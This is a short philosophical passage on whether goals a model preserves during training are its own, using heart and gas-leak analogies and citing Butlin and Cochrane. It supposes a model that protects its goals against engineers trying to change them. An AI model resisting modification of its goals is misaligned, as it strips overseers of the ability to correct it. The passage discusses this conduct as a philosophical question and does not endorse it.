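Even if a model's choices in training preserved a goal, that might not make the goal the model's own. The goal would persist partly because of its effects, as hearts persist because they pump blood. Butlin mentions an old counterexample to the idea that such a history always creates a purpose. A gas leak may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but preventing repairs isn't the leak's purpose. Unlike the leak, a model that protected its goals would represent the threat and choose how to respond. On the dispositional theory, that might be enough for a desire to keep those goals. Cochrane would still ask what the model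 stood to lose. Whatever the answer, engineers trying to change the goals would face the same resistance.
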